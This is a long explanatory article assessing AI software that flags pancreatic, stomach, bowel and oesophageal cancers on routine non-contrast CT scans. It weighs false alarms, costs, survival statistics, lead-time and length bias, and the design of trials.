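These procedures are riskier for old and sick patients. 紫牛新闻's *体检指标异常，98岁老人查出早期胰腺癌* (2026) describes a 98-year-old man in Jiangsu province whose blood tests, not an AI alert, had raised suspicion of cancer. He had heart disease, diabetes and high blood pressure and had suffered a stroke, so the anaesthetists first checked whether his heart, lungs and mind could cope. The doctors then used endoscopic ultrasound to find a lump of 2.1 by 1.6 centimetres, and steered a needle past the blood vessels to sample it. They confirmed ductal adenocarcinoma within 48 hours of his admission. The risk was worthwhile for him, but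 someone with a false alarm would have faced the same risk without any benefit.

A harmless finding can also lead to years of follow-up. Ding says that pancreatic cysts are very common, that few become cancerous, and that it is safe to check a cyst of about one centimetre once a year. A person who went to hospital with a cough may then need a pancreatic scan every year.

Jin's team is working on a way to send fewer people for these tests. He described it to 郜 and 张 as a "brake system", in which the software sorts patients by risk and a liquid biopsy, a blood test for traces of a tumour, helps to decide who needs attention. Cao and colleagues report that such blood tests have a specificity above 99% but detect only about 50% to 60% of early pancreatic cancers. If doctors gave one to the 111 people whom PANDA would flag in the example above, and the two tests' errors were unrelated, it would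 remove about 99 of the 100 false alarms but could miss nearly half of the 11 cancers. Doctors could more safely use it to decide whom to examine first than whom to send home.

### Did hundreds of people get a fright for nothing?

Goenka's worry that hundreds of healthy people in Ningbo had been frightened and tested for nothing was reasonable, but the number was probably lower.

Doctors wanted to follow up about 300 people, of whom about two dozen had cancer. At most about 276 people could therefore have been frightened unnecessarily, and probably fewer, because the hospital couldn't contact all 300. The patients flagged in the other 1,100 alerts presumably never heard about them.

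Many of the people who did get a false alarm probably weren't healthy either, since cysts and pancreatitis also trigger alerts. The Shanghai test gives a rough idea of how many were healthy. At its rate of six doubtful false alarms in 16,420, doctors in Ningbo would have been left with about 66 among 180,000 scans. This may be too low, because the Shanghai researchers were judging old scans and didn't have to decide whether to phone anyone. A reasonable guess is that between several dozen and 200 people with a normal pancreas were worried for a few days.

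Goenka's worry about invasive tests is harder to assess because nobody has reported how many of the 300 had endoscopic ultrasound, a needle biopsy or an operation for something harmless. Unnecessary operations would be by far the worst of these, and even a few would matter more than a hundred needless phone calls. Zhu's team must know these numbers, and publishing them would address Goenka's worry better than reporting another total of cancers found.

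### The comparison with mammography

Cao and colleagues defend a predictive value of 10% by comparing it with those of three tests that the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends: 4.4% for mammography, 3.8% for low-dose CT for lung cancer and 3.7% for a DNA test of stool for bowel cancer.

A radiologist reads a mammogram before anyone calls it suspicious, so the 4.4% figure for mammography is best compared with the 8% of Ningbo follow-ups that led to a cancer, rather than the 2% of alerts that did. By that measure, PANDA plus a doctor does better than mammography, if the Ningbo figures are right.

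But predictive value leaves out most of what makes a screening test worthwhile. A false alarm about the pancreas can do more harm than one about the breast, because the pancreas lies behind the stomach and is dangerous to operate on, whereas doctors can easily reach a breast lump with a needle. Breast cancer is also much more common, so mammography finds many more cancers per person screened. The Task Force recommends the other tests because it judged that their benefits outweigh their harms, a judgment it has not made about any test for pancreatic cancer.

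### The cost of each cancer found

With a predictive value of 10%, ten people need a follow-up test for each ductal adenocarcinoma found. Cao and colleagues calculate that ten tests cost $1,264 to $1,685 in Shanghai, or about $126 to $169 each, depending on whether doctors choose contrast-enhanced CT, MRI or endoscopic ultrasound. An engineer at DAMO Academy told 申 that one false alarm from the academy's oesophageal cancer software can cost a patient a similar amount, over 1,000 yuan.

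The Ningbo counts allow a more realistic estimate. This table uses the same prices and assumes one test per person:

| What is counted | Tests per cancer | Cost per cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cao and colleagues' forecast | 10 | $1,300–1,700 |
| Ningbo, all cancers | 12.5 | $1,600–2,100 |
| Ningbo, early cancers only | 21 | $2,700–3,600 |
| Ningbo, if doctors had missed only six of the cancers | 50 | $6,300–8,400 |
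| Ningbo, if every alert had led to a test | 58 | $7,400–9,800 |

The row for six missed cancers is arguably the most important because it counts only the cancers the hospital wouldn't have found anyway. Six is a rough guess from the hospital's early figures. The last row shows that testing everyone with an alert, without the doctors' review, would cost more than four times as much.

All of these estimates are too low because they leave out the cost of the software, the doctors' time, repeat tests and years of checks on harmless cysts. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that prices could be higher in Western countries and that only further studies can show whether the method is cost-effective. But even several times the highest figure in the table would not be an outrageous price for catching a pancreatic cancer while surgeons can still remove it.

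The estimates also leave out the cost of the original scan, which is reasonable only if a doctor would have ordered it anyway. By the end of 2025, the Ningbo hospital had run PANDA on about 7,500 scans for each cancer found. At the hospital's price of about $25 per scan, inviting people in just to check the pancreas would have added nearly $190,000 to the cost of finding each cancer.

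## Does earlier detection make patients live longer?

A few thousand dollars is a reasonable price for finding a cancer only if the patient benefits. Newser's *AI Tool in China Catching Early Pancreatic Cancer* (2026) repeats what Zhu told the Times about the patients whose early cancers PANDA helped to find in Ningbo: "I think you can 100 percent say AI saved their lives."

Early detection probably helps some people with pancreatic cancer live longer, but nobody has shown that PANDA does. The survival figures that newspapers quote in its favour come either from a different kind of screening or from a trial whose design is unpublished.

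The argument for early detection is that patients are much more likely to survive five years if their pancreatic cancer is found before it spreads. Shen and colleagues put five-year survival at 44% for cancers still confined to the pancreas, 16% for those that have reached nearby tissue and 3% for those that have spread to distant organs. For the smallest tumours, at stage IA, it is over 80%. Some of this difference would exist even if treatment did nothing, for three reasons.

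### Why survival figures can mislead

Doctors measure survival from the date of diagnosis, so an earlier diagnosis lengthens it even if the patient dies on the same day. Statisticians call this extra time lead time. For example, if 100 people each die eight months after their symptoms lead to a diagnosis, their one-year survival is 0%. If an alert had brought every diagnosis forward by six months but earlier treatment had made no difference, all 100 would have died 14 months after diagnosis. One-year survival would have been 100%, even though nobody would have lived longer.

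Screening also tends to catch slow-growing tumours more often than fast-growing ones. This is called length bias. Suppose ten fast tumours and ten slow ones appear in a town every year. A fast tumour is visible on a scan for six months before it causes symptoms, and a slow one for two years. On any given day, about five people have a fast tumour that a scan could find, and about 20 have a slow one. If everyone had a scan that day, 80% of the tumours found would be slow, although only half of all new tumours are. People with slow tumours live longer anyway, so the patients found by scanning would do better than average even if nobody treated them.

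Survival rates are most misleading when screening finds tumours that would never have caused harm, which is called overdiagnosis. Suppose that 100 people in a region develop pancreatic cancer and ten are alive five years later. Screening then finds the same 100 cancers plus 25 harmless tumours. Those 25 people are also alive after five years, so the survival rate rises from 10% to 28% (35 of 125). But 90 people have still died, and another 25 have had treatment they didn't need.

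Overdiagnosis is probably uncommon for ductal adenocarcinoma, because few people could live with one for years without harm. It can still happen to someone who is old or ill enough to die of something else first. PANDA also flags slow-growing tumours and cysts that might turn into cancer, for which overdiagnosis is a bigger risk.

A rise in the share of cancers found early does not prove a benefit either. In the last example, the 25 harmless tumours would count as early cancers and raise that share, even though as many people as before had late cancers. A fall in the number of late cancers would be more convincing.

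The best solution is to count deaths among everyone in two large groups, one with screening and one without, whether or not they get cancer. Lead time doesn't change the date of a death, and harmless tumours don't add any deaths. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, both groups should also have the same mix of fast- and slow-growing tumours.

### Did the operations save Fang and Qiu?

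Fang and Qiu both had neuroendocrine tumours, which usually grow slowly and can be visible on scans for years before they cause symptoms. A scan taken for another reason is therefore especially likely to find one, an effect called length bias. Among the cancers that doctors had missed in the Shanghai test, two were neuroendocrine tumours and two were ductal adenocarcinomas, which are more than ten times as common in the population. Length bias would lead one to expect this, but four patients are too few to prove anything.

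Guidelines from European and North American specialist societies allow doctors to watch some of these tumours with regular scans instead of operating. The decision depends mainly on the tumour's size and grade. Pathologists grade a tumour by measuring the share of cells in a tissue sample that are preparing to divide. That share is under 3% in grade 1, 3% to 20% in grade 2, and more than 20% in grade 3.

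Doctors can usually monitor a grade 1 tumour without operating if it is under one centimetre and causes no symptoms. For tumours between one and two centimetres, they also consider the patient's age, health and wishes, and a higher grade or a blocked pancreatic duct makes surgery more advisable. They generally recommend surgery for tumours over two centimetres, and for smaller ones that produce hormones or seem to have spread to the lymph nodes.

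Qiu's tumour was under two centimetres, so monitoring it instead of operating may have been an option. Nobody seems to have published its grade, or the grade or size of Fang's tumour. Surgery could still have been a sensible choice for Qiu, who was 57 and would otherwise have faced decades of scans and some risk that the tumour would spread. But there isn't enough information to say that surgery saved either man's life.

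郜 and 张 describe another patient, Fan, a 77-year-old woman whose cancer showed up on a non-contrast CT after bile duct surgery. Surgeons removed it, and she said she needed no chemotherapy or other drugs afterwards. Doctors normally recommend chemotherapy after removing a ductal adenocarcinoma, so she may have had a different type of tumour, or they may have thought the drugs too risky at her age. Her case is encouraging but leaves the same doubt as Fang's and Qiu's.

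Zhu's claim is more plausible for the patients with ductal adenocarcinoma, but doctors would have found some of their cancers anyway. An earlier rough estimate was that doctors had missed about six of the two dozen cancers counted by the end of 2025. If all six were early ductal adenocarcinomas, and an alert raised each patient's chance of living five years from 10% to between 44% and 84%, two to four more people would be alive after five years. The 44% figure is for cancers confined to the pancreas, and the 84% is the stage IA figure in TrialX's *AI-powered Early Detection for Pancreatic Cancer Via Non-contrast CT*.

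That estimate is generous because it accepts the survival figures as they stand and makes the most favourable assumptions about all six patients. Saving two to four lives would still be impressive for one hospital in little more than a year.

### Where the 9.8 years come from

The most impressive survival figure in this debate comes from screening that did not use PANDA or any other AI. Patients whose cancer was found through that screening survived a median of 9.8 years, compared with 1.5 years for other patients.

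The figure comes from *The Multicenter Cancer of Pancreas Screening Study* (2022), a report from CAPS, an American programme that has followed people at high risk of pancreatic cancer since 1998. These participants had inherited a dangerous gene variant or had several relatives with the disease. They had an MRI or an endoscopic ultrasound every year, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Regular Screening of People at High Risk for Pancreatic Cancer Pays Off* (2022).

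Of the 1,731 people who joined the programme, 26 developed ductal adenocarcinoma. Doctors found 19 of these cancers during surveillance and seven outside it. Eleven of the 19 were at stage I, whereas six of the other seven had already reached stage IV, meaning they had spread to distant organs. Median survival was 9.8 years for the 19 patients and 1.5 years for the seven.

The seven had stopped coming for their yearly tests. They might have been less healthy than those who kept coming, or less inclined to see a doctor about symptoms. Survival for the 19 was also counted from a scan they had while they felt well, which makes it look longer. *Early detection and interception in hepato-pancreatic-biliary cancers*, a review from November 2026, warns that the two groups are not directly comparable.

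Medians from such small groups can also move by years if researchers slightly change which patients they count or how long they follow them. A later analysis of the same programme, for example, counted 20 cancers found by screening instead of 19, and reported a median of 144 months, or 12 years.

Chinese coverage has garbled the figure. According to 夏, Zhang said that pancreatic cancer found through screening has a "five-year survival rate" of 9.8 years, but a survival rate is a percentage. In the American study, the median survival was 9.8 years and the five-year survival rate was 73.3%. 夏 doesn't mention that study, and puts the figure between a description of PANDA's accuracy and the hospital's results in Ningbo, so readers would easily assume that it describes PANDA's patients.

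A 2024 review shows how such a mix-up can start. In *Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma*, Anghel, Grasu and colleagues quote the 9.8-year figure correctly and say that it applies to people at high risk, but they do so at the start of a section on AI detection, two paragraphs before they introduce PANDA.

### What the high-risk programme does show

The later analysis is a better guide to whether early detection helps. *Pancreatic Cancer Surveillance and Survival of High-Risk Individuals* (Blackford, Canto and colleagues, 2024) compared all 26 patients from CAPS with 1,504 patients from an American cancer registry, matched by age, sex, race and year of diagnosis. The surveillance group included people who had dropped out, which makes the comparison fairer.

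The surveillance patients lived a median of 61.7 months after diagnosis, compared with 8.0 months for the registry patients. Five-year survival was 50% in the surveillance group and 9% in the registry group, but the surveillance group had only 26 patients, so its figure could be anywhere from 32% to 80%.

Blackford and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of lead time. They assumed that a tumour is detectable for an average of three, six or 12 months before it causes symptoms, and shortened the surveillance patients' survival accordingly:

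| Assumed detectable period | Death rate of registry patients, relative to surveillance patients |
| --- | --- |
| No correction | 4.2 times as high |
| 3 months | 3.9 times as high |
| 6 months | 3.7 times as high |
| 12 months | 3.3 times as high |

So if 12 months is about right, lead time explains only a small part of the difference. That figure seems reasonable, since Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an average tumour can grow from T1, the smallest size category, to T4, the most advanced, in a little over a year. But if many tumours were detectable for two or three years, the correction would be too small.

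The correction also doesn't deal with length bias. Pathologists gave 16% of the surveillance patients' tumours the most aggressive-looking grades, compared with 37% in the registry. This could mean that yearly tests mostly caught slower-growing tumours, although the registry lacked a grade for about two-thirds of its patients. People who volunteer for yearly tests may also be healthier, and the surveillance patients received treatment at expert centres.

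Other programmes have had much worse results. Shen and colleagues describe a Dutch programme that gave people at high risk both an MRI and an endoscopic ultrasound every year. Surgeons could operate on 60% of the cancers, but median survival was only 18 months. In another Dutch study, which also corrected for lead time, five-year survival was 32.4%. Blackford and colleagues suggest that differences in tests, treatment and tumour biology might explain the gap, and note that some Dutch patients refused surgery.

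These programmes probably extend some people's lives. A difference of more than four years in median survival is hard to explain by lead time alone, and surgery is the only treatment that can cure the disease. It is less clear how much of this benefit would carry over to PANDA. People in these programmes had sensitive tests every year, whereas PANDA reads whatever scan a patient has, and the patient may not have another for years. About half of the cancers in the latest Ningbo count were past the early stage.

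### The Shanghai figures

The only survival figures that might come from patients screened with PANDA are in 夏's report of September 2026. In a clinical trial in Shanghai, 57% of the cancers in the screened group were early-stage. After a year, 90% of the patients in that group were alive, compared with 49% in the control group.

These numbers would be remarkable if the two groups were otherwise alike, but 夏 doesn't explain how the researchers formed the groups. The report doesn't specify whether they assigned people at random, how many patients there were, or whether the trial used PANDA. It cites no paper, and searches turned up none.

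Shanghai's Changhai Hospital leads at least two studies that might be the source of the figures. One checks ordinary non-contrast scans, but its registered plan has no unscreened control group. The hospital says the other, ESPRIT-AI, follows people at higher risk, such as those with new diabetes or a family history of the disease. If the figures come from ESPRIT-AI, they would be weak evidence about ordinary patients.

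Without knowing how the study was designed, nobody can tell how much of the difference is real. The control group might be patients who went to a doctor because they felt ill. In that case, lead time, the extra time patients know about their cancer because screening found it earlier, could produce nearly the whole result even if nobody lived longer. If 49% of patients survive a year after diagnosis and deaths occur at a steady rate, about 89% are alive after two months. If screening found the same cancers ten months earlier without prolonging anyone's life, patients one year after diagnosis would be only two months past the point when doctors would otherwise have found the cancer, so about 89% would be alive. If screening found the cancers six months earlier, 70% would be alive after a year.

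One-year survival is a particularly poor measure because a plausible lead time covers most of the year. Five-year survival would be more informative, though still biased. Group size also matters, since in a group of seven patients, four early cancers are enough to give a figure of 57%.

The figures may still reflect a real benefit. Across China, doctors find fewer than 5% of pancreatic cancers early, and length bias would have to be very strong to raise that share to 57% by itself. The researchers could settle most of these doubts by publishing how they chose the control group and how many people in each group died of pancreatic cancer.

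### Screening can also shorten lives

Even if screening helps some patients live longer, others may die from operations they didn't need. In the latest phase of *The Multicenter Cancer of Pancreas Screening Study*, doctors found nine cancers during surveillance, and surgeons also operated on eight people who turned out not to have cancer. Three of the eight had severe precancerous changes, so their operations may have prevented a cancer. The other five had only mild changes.

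Researchers have used computer models to estimate whether the gains outweigh the losses. *The impact of pancreatic cancer screening on life expectancy*, a review of these models, includes one in which everybody has a single MRI at the age of 50. The model assumes that the scan detects 56% of cysts and early cancers and has a specificity of 97%. The result depends heavily on how many patients die from the treatment:

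| Patients who die from treatment | Average effect on life expectancy |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 2 to 3 days longer |
| 2% | 3 to 4 days shorter |
| 10% | 27 to 31 days shorter |

These figures are averages over everyone screened. Most people in the model lose nothing, while a few gain or lose years. In the large American study that the Preventive Services Task Force considered, 3.7% of patients died within 30 days of pancreatic surgery. At that death rate, screening everybody with this MRI would shorten lives on average. Fewer patients die at expert centres, and Blackford and colleagues report no deaths from surgery among people in high-risk programmes like theirs.

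The results are better for people at high risk, but screening more often doesn't always help. For people with roughly two to five times the usual risk, a single MRI at 50 added about four to six days on average, while yearly MRIs took away between one and 13 days. For people at still higher risk, yearly screening added up to 158 days.

The models don't cover PANDA, which has a higher specificity than the MRI in the example and would lead to fewer unnecessary operations. But they show why it matters how many people in Ningbo had surgery for something harmless. The hospital hasn't published that number. If one person in every thousand scanned died from an unnecessary operation, that death could cancel out the benefit of finding someone else's cancer early.

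### What the registered studies can show

*Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, the review from October 2026, looked for a study showing that such software benefits patients and found none. Its authors didn't search exhaustively and say that this doesn't prove no such study exists. But they last searched in the month the review came out, so they are unlikely to have missed a large trial.

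The review also shows that randomised trials of AI are possible in this field, since researchers have run a few with software that helps doctors perform endoscopic ultrasound. Those trials tested whether doctors recognised lesions better, but didn't track how long patients lived.

Two studies of screening with DAMO Academy's software are under way (NCT06638866 and NCT07117045 in the American trial registry). Neither assigns patients at random.

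The smaller study, Jin's NCT06638866, covers 5,000 people with routine scans. Two radiologists independently check every alert, and patients whose scans still look suspicious have blood tests and more scans. Doctors spend at least a year following up patients whose results are negative. The study should show how many people are called back and how many alerts are correct.

According to Syfrah, the software flagged the patients in both of the study's groups, one with suspected ductal adenocarcinoma and the other with suspected precancerous growths. Comparing them can't show what happens to people without screening. The researchers plan to record survival over five years, but at the usual rate of 13 cancers per 100,000 adults a year, a group of 5,000 would include fewer than one new case a year. The survival results could easily describe one or two people. The study is also due to end in December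 2030, too early for a full five years of follow-up on anyone who joined after 2025.

NCT07117045 is Changhai Hospital's far larger study, in 400,000 people aged 50 and over who have no symptoms. Each gets a low-dose chest CT every year, and PANDA reads the scans. A team of specialists reviews the alerts and decides whom to call back. According to Syfrah, the sites include the Ningbo hospital and two companies that run check-up centres.

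TrialX's *Artificial Intelligence-powered Low-Dose Computed Tomography for Screening of Pancreatic Cancer* will count the unnecessary invasive tests and operations that follow false alarms, numbers that are missing from Ningbo. Because it scans so many people every year, it should also give a reliable figure for the share of cancers that are early and still operable. But it can't show whether patients live longer, because death isn't one of its outcomes and everyone in the study gets the software. It can't detect overdiagnosis either, because removing a real tumour looks like a success even if the tumour would never have harmed the patient. The study is due to end in December 2032.

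The abandoned 2024 plan for testing PANDA Plus came closest to a proper comparison. The outcomes listed on Epistemonikos include long-term survival, cancer stage and whether surgeons could remove the cancer. The plan was to randomly assign radiologists instead of patients, which can still be a fair test if chance also determines which radiologist reads each patient's scan. But asking radiologists for their opinion both before and after they saw the software's result would have made it harder to isolate the software's effect on patients.

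### What a stronger trial would need

A better test of AI in cancer screening comes from Sweden. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with the help of AI or by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms.

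The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. If the extra tumours the software found were all harmless, finding them shouldn't have reduced the number of interval cancers. That number was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The Swedish trial didn't test whether AI reduces deaths. It had less need to, because earlier randomised trials had already found that mammography saves lives, so the main question was whether AI could read the scans as well as radiologists. No such proof exists for pancreatic screening, so a trial would have to show that screening itself is worthwhile.

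Such a trial would need many more people because pancreatic cancer is so rare. Among 106,000 adults, about 14 develop it each year, or seven in each half of the trial. A standard formula gives the number of deaths that a trial with two equal groups needs:

*Deaths* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln *R*)²

*R* is the death rate with screening divided by the rate without it. The number 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking chance for an effect to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If screening cut deaths from pancreatic cancer by a fifth, *R* would be 0.8 and the trial would need about 630 deaths.

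Nearly as many people die of pancreatic cancer each year as develop it, so 12 deaths per 100,000 adults a year is a reasonable assumption. Over five years, that would mean 60 deaths per 100,000 adults without screening, or 48 if screening cut the death rate by a fifth. The trial would then need about 1.2 million people to reach 630 deaths. Even if screening halved the death rate, the trial would need about 145,000 people.

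Older people are more likely to get the disease, so a trial that enrolled only them could be smaller. If the death rate among people over 50 were three times as high, about 390,000 of them would be enough to detect a one-fifth reduction in deaths. NCT07117045 is almost exactly that size, so it could have tested whether screening saves lives if half of its participants had gone without the software. Participants would probably have needed repeated scans, as the study plans, because a single scan can only help people whose tumour is already detectable.

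Specialists doubt that anyone will run such a trial among people at high risk. Shen and colleagues think researchers are unlikely to leave a group unscreened, and Blackford and colleagues say the disease is too rare. The first objection is much weaker for ordinary patients, whom doctors don't currently screen. The size of the trial is also less of an obstacle, because PANDA reads scans that hospitals take anyway. Researchers could introduce the software in randomly chosen hospitals first and use death records to compare patients there with patients at the other hospitals. Chinese hospitals take over 100 million non-contrast scans a year, so finding a million patients would not be difficult.

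A trial would also have to compare patients from the same years, because treatment for late-stage cancer is improving. In a trial reported in 2026, patients whose pancreatic cancer had already spread lived months longer on daraxonrasib, a pill that blocks the RAS proteins driving most pancreatic cancers, than on chemotherapy. Comparing PANDA's patients with people who fell ill before the drug arrived could therefore make the software look better than it is. Finding the cancer early still matters, because the drug doesn't cure patients whose cancer has spread.

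## Does the method work for other cancers?

DAMO Academy's software can also find cancers of the stomach, bowel and oesophagus (the tube that carries food to the stomach) on non-contrast CT. But it misses about half of the earliest stomach cancers and nearly half of the precancerous lesions in the oesophagus. Its stomach model also raises far more false alarms than PANDA.

DAMO Academy turned to other cancers because pancreatic cancer is so rare. 陈然 writes that Zhang and a colleague, Xu Minfeng, worried that PANDA would never spread widely. They had the same worry about the academy's model for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. Few people would book a check-up just to rule out a rare disease, but more might come if the same scan could reveal several common ones. The academy calls this approach "one scan, multiple checks".

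This reason applies mainly to check-up centres, which have to attract customers. A hospital that runs PANDA on scans it has already taken doesn't. It could still gain from checking for more diseases, because its staff would find more cancers per thousand scans, but only if false alarms didn't increase even faster.

The academy eventually wants to cover the seven cancers that kill the most people in China: lung, liver, stomach, colorectal, oesophageal, pancreatic and breast cancer. 陈然 compares about 200 yuan for one CT with at least 3,000 yuan for the usual tests for all seven. This comparison makes the software look cheaper than it is, because the 200 yuan doesn't include follow-up tests. 申 also points out that one scan can't cover all seven cancers, since chest and abdominal scans show different organs. According to EHangzhou (2025), a Hangzhou government website, the academy's pilot programmes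 also look for osteoporosis and fatty liver.

Another group, at ShanghaiTech University, describes a model that screens for both breast and lung cancer on one non-contrast scan (*Professor Xuejun Qian's Team at the School of Biomedical Engineering*, 2026).

### Why hollow organs are harder

The stomach, bowel and oesophagus are hollow, unlike the pancreas, and they squeeze, stretch and collapse. A thick patch in the wall might be a cancer or just a fold. The earliest cancers lie within the lining and barely change the thickness of the wall.

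Tumours are particularly hard to find in the oesophagus, which is about 25 centimetres long, normally closed, and right beside the beating heart. Wang Qifeng, a cancer doctor at Sichuan Cancer Hospital who worked on the oesophageal model, told 申 that doctors count a change there as abnormal only if it exceeds five millimetres. Guo Guangyu, an algorithm specialist at DAMO Academy, compared finding an early lesion to looking for a small ball of fluff on a crumpled trouser leg.

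A small cancer in the stomach lining is also unlikely to cause an indirect sign as obvious as the widened duct that helps PANDA detect pancreatic cancer.

### Stomach cancer

DAMO Academy and Zhejiang Cancer Hospital introduced GRAPE, the stomach model, in *AI-based large-scale screening of gastric cancer from noncontrast CT imaging*, a 2025 Nature Medicine paper. Like PANDA, it marks out the organ and then searches it for tumours. The researchers trained it on 3,470 people with stomach cancer and 3,250 without, then tested it on 18,160 patients from 16 other centres. Its sensitivity there was 81.7% and its specificity was 90.5%, both well below PANDA's results at other hospitals.

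In that test, GRAPE flagged 92% of the most advanced tumours (stage T4) but only 51% of T1 tumours, which have not grown beyond the inner layers of the stomach wall. It was better at detecting early cancers when the stomach was well filled, so the researchers want people in their next trial to fill their stomachs before the scan. That could work in a planned screening programme, but people who have a CT for another reason, such as a cough, won't have filled their stomachs.

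Another problem is that GRAPE's results did not help radiologists find early cancers in the paper's reader study. Thirteen radiologists judged 297 scans alone, and again at least a month later with GRAPE's results. Their average sensitivity for advanced cancers rose from 74% to 83% with the results. For the 34 early cancers, their sensitivity was 18% without the results and 16% with them, while GRAPE alone reached 53%. The radiologists must have dismissed most of the early cancers that GRAPE flagged.

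DAMO Academy's supporters rely on a doctor's review to remove false alarms, but with the stomach, that review could also dismiss most of the early cancers. The only reliable check is a gastroscopy, a type of endoscopy in which a doctor passes a camera down the patient's throat. Fewer than 30% of patients in China agree to an endoscopy when a doctor advises one, according to Cheng Xiangdong, a stomach surgeon at Zhejiang Cancer Hospital quoted in the South China Morning Post.

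The researchers also ran GRAPE on past scans from two regional hospitals in Zhejiang:

| | Fenghua | Pingyang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients scanned | 20,097 | 21,081 |
| Patients flagged | 1,248 (6.2%) | 3,397 (16.1%) |
| Stomach cancers among them | 289 | 556 |
| Known cancers GRAPE missed | 37 | 49 |
| Estimated specificity | 95.1% | 86.1% |

The paper emphasises that 24.5% of flagged patients in Fenghua and 17.7% in Pingyang had stomach cancer, counting only those who had a gastroscopy or a year of follow-up. But the disease was unusually common at these hospitals. Including the cancers GRAPE missed, 1.6% of everyone scanned in Fenghua and 2.9% in Pingyang had it, whereas gastroscopy screening normally finds it in about 1.2% of people. Around 60% of the patients whose cancers GRAPE flagged had abdominal symptoms, so doctors probably suspected many of those cancers already.

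In the general population, a much smaller share of alerts would be correct. If 30 of 100,000 people had stomach cancer and GRAPE performed as it did in Fenghua, it would find about 27 of them and raise about 4,900 false alarms. Only about one in 180 flagged people would have cancer.

GRAPE's alert rate was about 6% in Fenghua but 16% in Pingyang, so it is risky to rely on results from one hospital. *Stratified management of residual gastric cancer risk after Helicobacter pylori eradication*, a review, uses the Fenghua figure when it praises GRAPE for reducing the share of people who need a gastroscopy from the 20% to 25% selected by questionnaires. At Pingyang's rate, the reduction is much smaller.

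GRAPE might still bring some diagnoses forward. At Zhejiang Cancer Hospital, 11 patients had a scan in the six months before doctors diagnosed their stomach cancer, and GRAPE flagged seven of them. One had the scan because of lung nodules. Doctors who later reviewed it thought the tumour was probably at stage T2, but by the time of diagnosis it had reached T4. GRAPE gave a very low score to a scan the same patient had eight months before that, so it would have given months of warning rather than years.

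### Bowel cancer

COCA, the model for colorectal cancer, raises far fewer false alarms. Chen, Qiu and colleagues trained it on 1,321 patients with the disease and 1,357 people without it (*Colorectal cancer detection using non-contrast CT and deep learning*, 2026). They then tested it on past scans from two groups of consecutive patients. It had a sensitivity of 88.2% and a specificity of 99.5% in the first group, which had about 9,000 people. In the second group, about 18,400 people at another site, its sensitivity was 86.6% and its specificity 99.8%.

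The researchers tested an original and an improved version, so the higher specificity probably belongs to the improved one, as with PANDA Plus. DAMO Academy's announcement, which Alibaba Cloud republished, gives the higher specificity for all 27,433 people.

COCA found five cancers that doctors had missed, about one for every 5,500 people. PANDA found missed cancers slightly more often in Shanghai, even though pancreatic cancer is much rarer. Doctors seem to have caught most of the bowel cancers themselves. In the second group, 63.4% of COCA's alerts were right, which implies that roughly 70 people had bowel cancer, so the five missed cancers were well under a tenth of the total.

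That predictive value would also be lower in ordinary screening. If one person in 2,000 had bowel cancer, COCA would find about four cancers and raise 20 false alarms among 10,000 people, so fewer than one alert in five would be correct. Many false alarms would still be medically useful. AJMC's *AI Model Flags Colorectal Cancer on Routine Noncontrast CT Scans* (2026) reports that the patients involved often had appendicitis, ulcerative colitis or other bowel inflammation.

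The researchers suggest that an expert should review the scan after an alert, before anyone contacts the patient. The definitive test is a colonoscopy, which requires the patient to empty the bowel with laxatives. Nobody has yet reported how many people would agree to one after an unexpected phone call. The researchers plan two studies that follow new patients, including one in people aged 45 to 75 without symptoms.

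### Oesophageal cancer

Wang Qifeng often sees patients in county hospitals who can no longer swallow food. One of them had been in hospital with pneumonia two years earlier, and the chest CT from that stay already showed a thickened oesophagus. The patient hadn't complained about swallowing, and the radiologist had looked only at the lungs.

EAGLE, which DAMO Academy and its partner hospitals published in Nature Medicine in September 2026, is meant to catch such cases. The main difficulty was teaching it where the early lesions were, because they are hardly visible even on the clearer contrast-enhanced scans. The team took each lesion's position, to the nearest centimetre, from endoscopic operation and pathology reports. A specialist radiologist then used this to find and outline the lesion on the contrast-enhanced scan, and a computer transferred the outline to the non-contrast scan, as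 it had for PANDA. Two doctors labelled each case separately, and a more experienced colleague settled any disagreements.

The team also had few low-dose scans of people with oesophageal cancer, because hospitals use a normal dose once they suspect a tumour. The team therefore degraded normal-dose scans by computer to imitate low-dose ones, and trained EAGLE on those.

Gefen (2026), in *AI spots esophageal cancer on CT scans months before diagnosis*, reports that researchers trained the AI, called EAGLE, on 6,813 patients from two Chinese centres and tested it on more than 80,000 people in China, the Czech Republic and Australia. Among about 11,500 patients from eight other centres, it caught 90% of the cancers with a specificity of 98.5%. After more training on cases from everyday hospital use, its specificity rose to 99.2%. Among 10,959 people without symptoms who came for a check-up, specificity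 was 99.94%, or about seven false alarms.

EAGLE detected 52.5% of high-grade precancerous lesions. Missing nearly half is a serious weakness, because doctors can treat these lesions most easily. While a lesion is still in the lining, they can remove it through an endoscope, and more than 95% of patients live at least five years. Still, it is impressive that the software detects any of these lesions on a scan without dye.

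The researchers also tried EAGLE on new hospital patients. It flagged 90 people, of whom 42 were not already being examined or treated for the problem. A team of specialists advised 16 of the 42 to have a gastroscopy. Only three did, and one of them had oesophageal cancer.

Finding one cancer in three examinations is encouraging, but the other 13 examinations were not done, so their results are unknown. It is also uncertain whether the specialists were right to dismiss the remaining 26 alerts. Zhou Jian, a radiologist at Sun Yat-sen University Cancer Center, said in New Express's *继胰腺、胃、肠癌后，阿里达摩院发布食管癌筛查AI模型* (2026) that the next task is to connect the alerts to radiologists' reviews, written reports and referrals for endoscopy.

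### The Suining simulation

EAGLE could also help doctors choose whom to examine in places where oesophageal cancer is common. More than 100 million people in China are at high risk of the disease, but Chinese hospitals perform only about 30 million upper endoscopies a year.

In July 2023 the researchers simulated screening in Suining, a city in Sichuan province. If everyone at high risk had an endoscopy, doctors would find a malignant lesion in 1.7% of them, or one for every 59 endoscopies. If only the people EAGLE flagged had an endoscopy, the share would rise to 5.2%, or one for every 19.

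This was a simulation, not a trial in which hospitals selected patients this way. Three of the oesophageal cancers in the group were older cases that the researchers had added by resampling. The disease is so uncommon that even three extra cases could noticeably change the result.

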